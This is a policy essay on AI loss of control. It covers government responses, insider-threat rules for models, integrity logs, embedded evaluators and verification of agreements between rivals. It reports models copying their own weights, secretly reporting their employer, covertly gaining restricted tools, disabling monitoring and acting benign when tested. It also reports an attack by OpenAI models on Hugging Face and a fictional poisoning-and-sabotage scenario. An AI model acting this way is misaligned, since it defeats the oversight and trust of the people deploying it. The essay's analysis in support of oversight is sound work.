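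By 30 November Burnham was discussing loss of control directly. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and quoted a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they remained highly uncertain. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

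Burnham went a little further than his advisers. The letter called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", but The Straits Times attributes that phrase to the letter.

The institute had unusual evidence that AI was already doing research at the companies. For example, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

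Burnham proposed four principles for an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The second would make developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and the third would let independent experts check their work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. The fourth is to make AI a force for good and keep it out of the hands of bad actors. This last principle could cover preventing theft, but the first three would matter even if nobody tried to steal a model.

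The measures Burnham could introduce soonest were mostly about cyberattacks. The work and pensions ministry had just suffered one that he thought AI had enabled, and he told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He promised a review of every department's defences and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with tougher rules for essential services and data centres. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair. Loss of control was now at the top of the government's agenda, but the government did not yet have a comparable bill to address it.

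### A warning in the Party's journal

Two weeks earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and could even threaten human survival.

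*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It may still be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for slower development. The warning takes up one sentence, after a longer discussion of faked recordings, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan's examples of where countries could begin cooperating are deliberately uncontroversial, and include climate warnings and disaster relief.

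The warning followed a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website that discussed the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary said that loss of control was increasingly accepted as a real risk, and blamed America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety.

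Chinese officials have taken differing positions on misalignment. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers described. A day later, the opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), also in The Straits Times, said China had dismissed the latest American warnings as "fearmongering" and was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

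Qing Yuan also makes an argument close to the displacement hypothesis, accusing "certain countries" of treating AI too broadly as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. According to the essay, this has destroyed the trust needed for joint work on risk assessment and military AI. Beijing has an obvious interest in ending the controls, and the essay omits the American complaints about espionage and distillation. But the mechanism is plausible, because governments that see each other mainly as thieves or bullies won't readily show each other how their most dangerous models behave.

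There has been some movement toward US-China cooperation on AI safety despite the rivalry. Trump had earlier turned down calls to work with China on it, but on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Jacquesthibs notes that China's official record of the meeting gives little more detail.

### AI Now's complaint about both camps

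The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, had a different objection to Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems could themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit their vulnerabilities.

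Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now developed the broader argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft traditionally start with a risk threshold, a limit on how much danger society will accept, and must then show that the system stays below it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own, a change the paper calls "safety revisionism". They say that talk of an arms race makes delay look dangerous, and that talk of extinction draws attention to speculative future systems. In their view, both help companies sell unreliable models to armed forces without meeting the standards required of other military equipment.

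The Pentagon's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" to move faster is a good example of the first half of this charge. The second half is less convincing for 2026, when many of the people most worried about losing control of AI asked for slower development and more outside testing.

Established safety engineering also has difficulty with misalignment. If a component passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, an engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the component behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises tests breaks the second assumption, so even a million passes might show very little about how often it fails in real use.

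But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that officials shouldn't abandon ordinary tests just because those tests can't detect every hidden goal. A model that gives a soldier the wrong coordinates is dangerous whatever its goals. Their criticism is also a reason not to count every speech about extinction as progress on safety, since a government can warn about superintelligence and still buy a chatbot that fails standards its own engineers wrote decades ago.

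### Deregulation came first

Theft is not the most obvious cause where misalignment has lost ground in policy since 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Its definition of such models included those that might evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Action Plan later said that the order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". If fear of theft had driven the decision, one would expect the administration to have kept the reporting duty on weight security, but it dropped that along with the rest.

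The renaming of the American institute shows the same motive. Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of the administration's preference for innovation. The Action Plan later discouraged agencies from directing AI-related funding to states with burdensome AI laws, which could put pressure on state rules about both weight security and loss of control.

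The timing also makes theft an unlikely main cause. Both renamings happened in the first half of 2025, while the White House's campaign against distillation and its memorandum on protecting AI companies came in 2026. Aschenbrenner and RAND had published their warnings before the renamings, so concern about theft could have had some influence. But the change of president is enough to explain the American decisions, and Kyle presented the British one as part of a programme for economic growth, national security and fighting crime.

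The recent gains have other explanations too. Burnham's change of emphasis followed months of incidents, warnings from the companies and advice from his own institute. There is no sign that concern about Chinese theft helped persuade him, so his speech can't be attributed to complementarity, just as the renamings can't be attributed to displacement.

The United States between the summers of 2025 and 2026 offers a somewhat better comparison, because the president stayed the same while concern about theft grew. Over that year, the administration remained interested in AI control but did not extend that interest to the companies' unreleased models. This counts against the idea that attention to theft must reduce attention to misalignment. However, officials might still have done more about misalignment after the attack on Hugging Face if they had been less busy with China.

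## Can one security programme serve both aims?

Officials focused on Chinese espionage might do more about misalignment if the programme they wanted against theft also covered it. Some people who set priorities for AI security already think this way. The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked deterring state theft and sabotage first for importance and permission systems for AI agents third. A project to work out how an advanced AI might attack the computers it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

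### Treating models like cleared staff

The US government defines an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition does not require malice, so it covers careless clerks as well as spies. The memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that AI models now fit this definition too.

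Models run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and staff can build agents there that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have behaved in ways that insider-threat officers would recognise. Some have secretly reported their employer to outsiders, which would be a leak if the information were classified, or copied their own weights, which might be theft of government property. Others have covertly gained access to restricted tools or tried to disable their monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in real use.

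Most of the government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency therefore has procedures for vetting, monitoring and removing an analyst who reads secret files, but may have none for a model that reads the same files. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to close this gap in three ways:

- Agencies would try to provoke each model into misbehaving, in conditions like those of its actual job.
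- They would monitor it continuously in use, and report and block misaligned actions.
- They would add controls that limit the damage from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring.

Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how to contain it, withdraw its access and review the case. A model's access would depend on how it continued to behave, whereas today an agency might judge it only once, when buying it.

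This would cover harm unrelated to theft, such as a model covertly sabotaging an intelligence analysis. It would also make officials who already handle insider threats responsible for dealing with misalignment.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Vetting officers ask about debts, foreign ties and past crimes because these help predict what a person will do. A model has no debts, and its record may reveal little about how the differently trained version that replaces it a few months later will behave. It also can't go to prison, so the threat of punishment may not deter it.

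An AI model also differs from a human analyst in that any fault in it is present in every copy. An agency that catches a treacherous analyst loses one person, but withdrawing a model's access could leave a whole department without its assistant overnight. A commander might therefore prefer to explain the warning signs away.

Tests are less reliable for models too, because a deceptive model may recognise them and appear benign (Apollo Research, 2026). People also behave well in interviews. The memorandum cites Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign state, and notes that some insiders hid their activities for decades.

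In other ways a model is easier to watch than a person. An agency can run the same test on thousands of copies, record every action and often read the model's reasoning. Monitoring and limits on access should therefore transfer better from people to models than vetting does. Apollo, which offers a monitoring product called Watcher, has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the wording of the rules.

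The director of national intelligence, the Pentagon and the task force that sets insider-threat standards would have to rewrite those rules, and Congress would have to amend any statute that mentions only people. The easy way to comply would be to add "AI systems" to the definition of an insider and keep the existing monitoring software. If that software mainly detects secrets leaving the network, the programme would protect against leaks but not sabotage. The memorandum also concentrates on models that agencies and contractors use, so its proposals would not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

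### Detecting tampering, whoever did it

Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all its critical development work once its models can automate AI research. AI would search these logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's Constitution.

Such records can protect a model's integrity as well as its secrecy. A developer can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of every dataset and every version of the weights, sign it, and store it where neither engineers nor models can alter it. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer can check that the model serving customers is the one it trained. If a model misbehaves, investigators can trace which data and code went into it and who supplied them.

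The method works the same way whether the culprit is a foreign agent, an angry engineer or the previous model. Banerjee and Aarne list four main kinds of attacker: states, human insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

A fictional scenario set in late 2028 illustrates the danger. Chinese operatives get into an AI company using stolen logins, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with text that will pass the filter. The company's next coding agent plants subtle flaws, but only in software that looks American. Researchers notice nine months later, and by then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code. The operatives don't need to steal the weights, so a company that guarded only against weight theft could still suffer this attack. A misaligned agent could do similar damage without any operatives.

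Integrity protection doesn't address ordinary misalignment. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and ordinary misalignment involves neither. The records of the game agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin would have shown no tampering. Fingerprints can prove that a company is using the model it trained, but only testing and monitoring can show whether that model has the goals the company wanted. The AI that reads the logs might also share the faults of the model it is checking, which is a reason to use one from a different developer.

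Banerjee and Aarne divide the work among several parts of the US government:

- Intelligence agencies would test the laboratories' defences, while private security firms tried to poison frontier models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on protecting AI throughout its development.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats.
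- Government research agencies would recruit three programme managers, for detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and AI control.

If money ran short, the parts closest to ordinary security would probably keep their funding, because the agencies already know how to test networks and share warnings. Research on subverted models and AI control is newer and would be easier to cut. Anthropic has already dropped one check of this kind, its routine comparison of training data with the Constitution, which had found nothing new. The standards institute could reduce the risk of such cuts by writing one set of guidance that requires developers to test for tampering by their own models as well as by intruders.

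### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Logs and monitors reassure outsiders only if someone other than the company can examine them. Amodei included such outside scrutiny in the outline for legislation he published in November 2026. The outline has five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit depends on the evaluators, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company is obeying it. In September Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

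An evaluator inside the company can look for misalignment that outside tests miss. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

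Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during internal use.
- The company would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

An outsider with a finished model can mainly test the second. Testing the others requires training records, internal logs and knowledge of how the company's monitors work.

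*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that examine theft and unintended behaviour together, along with misuse and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also covers both subjects, asking for an independent review of each frontier developer's risk reports and for protection against threats from both outside and inside the company.

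Embedded evaluation began at Anthropic in October. Six researchers from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access") (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

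Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

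Anthropic may have made the redactions in good faith. Evidence of how AI speeds up research often also shows how to speed it up, so even a narrow redaction rule can cover most of the important evidence. A company worried about foreign spies would have the same reason to withhold it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

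He is right that a voluntary evaluator is much weaker than a bank supervisor, because a bank can't refuse its supervisor access. A law could fix this by making access for evaluators compulsory. Staffing may improve too, since METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. Independence is harder to achieve, because the few people who can evaluate frontier models tend to know the people who build them. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no developer could pick the most lenient one.

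Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that visits by embedded evaluators "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has experience of working on weak terms, but it also has an interest in stronger ones because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

The outline has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Critics such as Sacks see it as an attempt to write rules that suit the company. Two parts of the outline count against that suspicion, since a company trying to protect itself would have opposed them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying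 the law should not protect companies from liability.

Mowshowitz supports both points but has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy. He considers even the safety standard that the company wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an evaluator could confirm that a company had fully followed its own policy, and its models could still be dangerous.

Evaluators are another target for spies. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the AI company's laptops, as Anthropic does, should reduce the danger.

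Congress would have to make access for outside evaluators compulsory. For now it depends on the companies, which pledged in the White House accord to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recounts. A developer could argue that a yearly inspection of its network security satisfies that pledge. The government could also accidentally narrow evaluations to security if it required every evaluator to hold a security clearance, which would shut out many alignment researchers. If the law required evaluators to examine unintended behaviour and internal models, a security inspection alone would be less likely to satisfy it.

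### Security as part of an agreement

The most ambitious design would make security part of an agreement between rivals. Anthropic's policy does not require developers to treat each other as threats to their model weights if they are bound by a credible shared safety regime.

Taken literally, this exemption would save little money. If China and the United States both joined the agreement, an American company would still have to keep out Russia's spy services and criminal gangs. China could also leave later, and no one could recover any weights it had copied in the meantime. Strong security is more useful for making an agreement acceptable in the first place.

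Katzke and Futerman's game helps to show why. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that holds back alone gets 0. Let *R* be the payoff for racing alone and *p* the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and *Rp* + (1 − *p*) for racing. If *R* is below 10, holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/(11 − *R*).

Suppose weights are easy to steal, so a government that breaks the agreement can take its rival's paused model, build on it and gain 9. Each government should then hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. If good security limits a cheat to its own model, cheating gains it only 6, and confidence of just over 20 per cent is enough. These payoffs are invented, but better security should lower the confidence needed whenever theft is a large part of what a cheat could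 gain.

Secrecy can undo this benefit. The shielding, isolated networks and compartments that keep thieves out also make it harder to see whether a laboratory is still training models. In the example, a government that is 40 per cent confident in its rival would accept the agreement once security was good. If the rival's new secrecy cut that confidence to 15 per cent, the government would refuse again.

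Even American companies struggle to assess each other's safety measures. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promise to match competitors' safety measures applies. It hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, meaning evidence that outsiders can check.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem among companies, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They would be much less convincing to a foreign government. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

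That may be tolerable between American companies, because the government can punish those that lie. China would have no such assurance about an American laboratory, and would hardly accept a METR report with most of the best evidence blacked out. The American government, in turn, would not give Chinese inspectors an employee's access to models it was guarding from Chinese spies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest some ways to check a company without exposing its secrets. A few auditors could examine sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and release only a summary. Between rival states, the second method would work only if both trusted the AI, which would require the same integrity checks that protect a model from tampering. An agreement to slow AI development might require less information than a full audit. Inspectors would need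 to know how much computing power was used in training and whether a new model had waited 90 days before helping to build the next one, but they might not need to see the weights or the methods.

Both governments would have to agree on the limits and the inspections, and the companies and chipmakers would have to make the inspections possible. The United States can improve security without a foreign partner, so security will probably come first. If the talks then fail, the United States will have strong protection from theft but no agreed limits or inspections.

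Designers could make a later agreement easier by planning for inspection now. Tamper-evident computing records, and chips that can prove what they have run, may have to be planned years ahead, like the slow-to-build features in the SL5 draft. If the first secure data centres lack them, a government that later wants to prove it has slowed down may have to rebuild its best-guarded facilities first.
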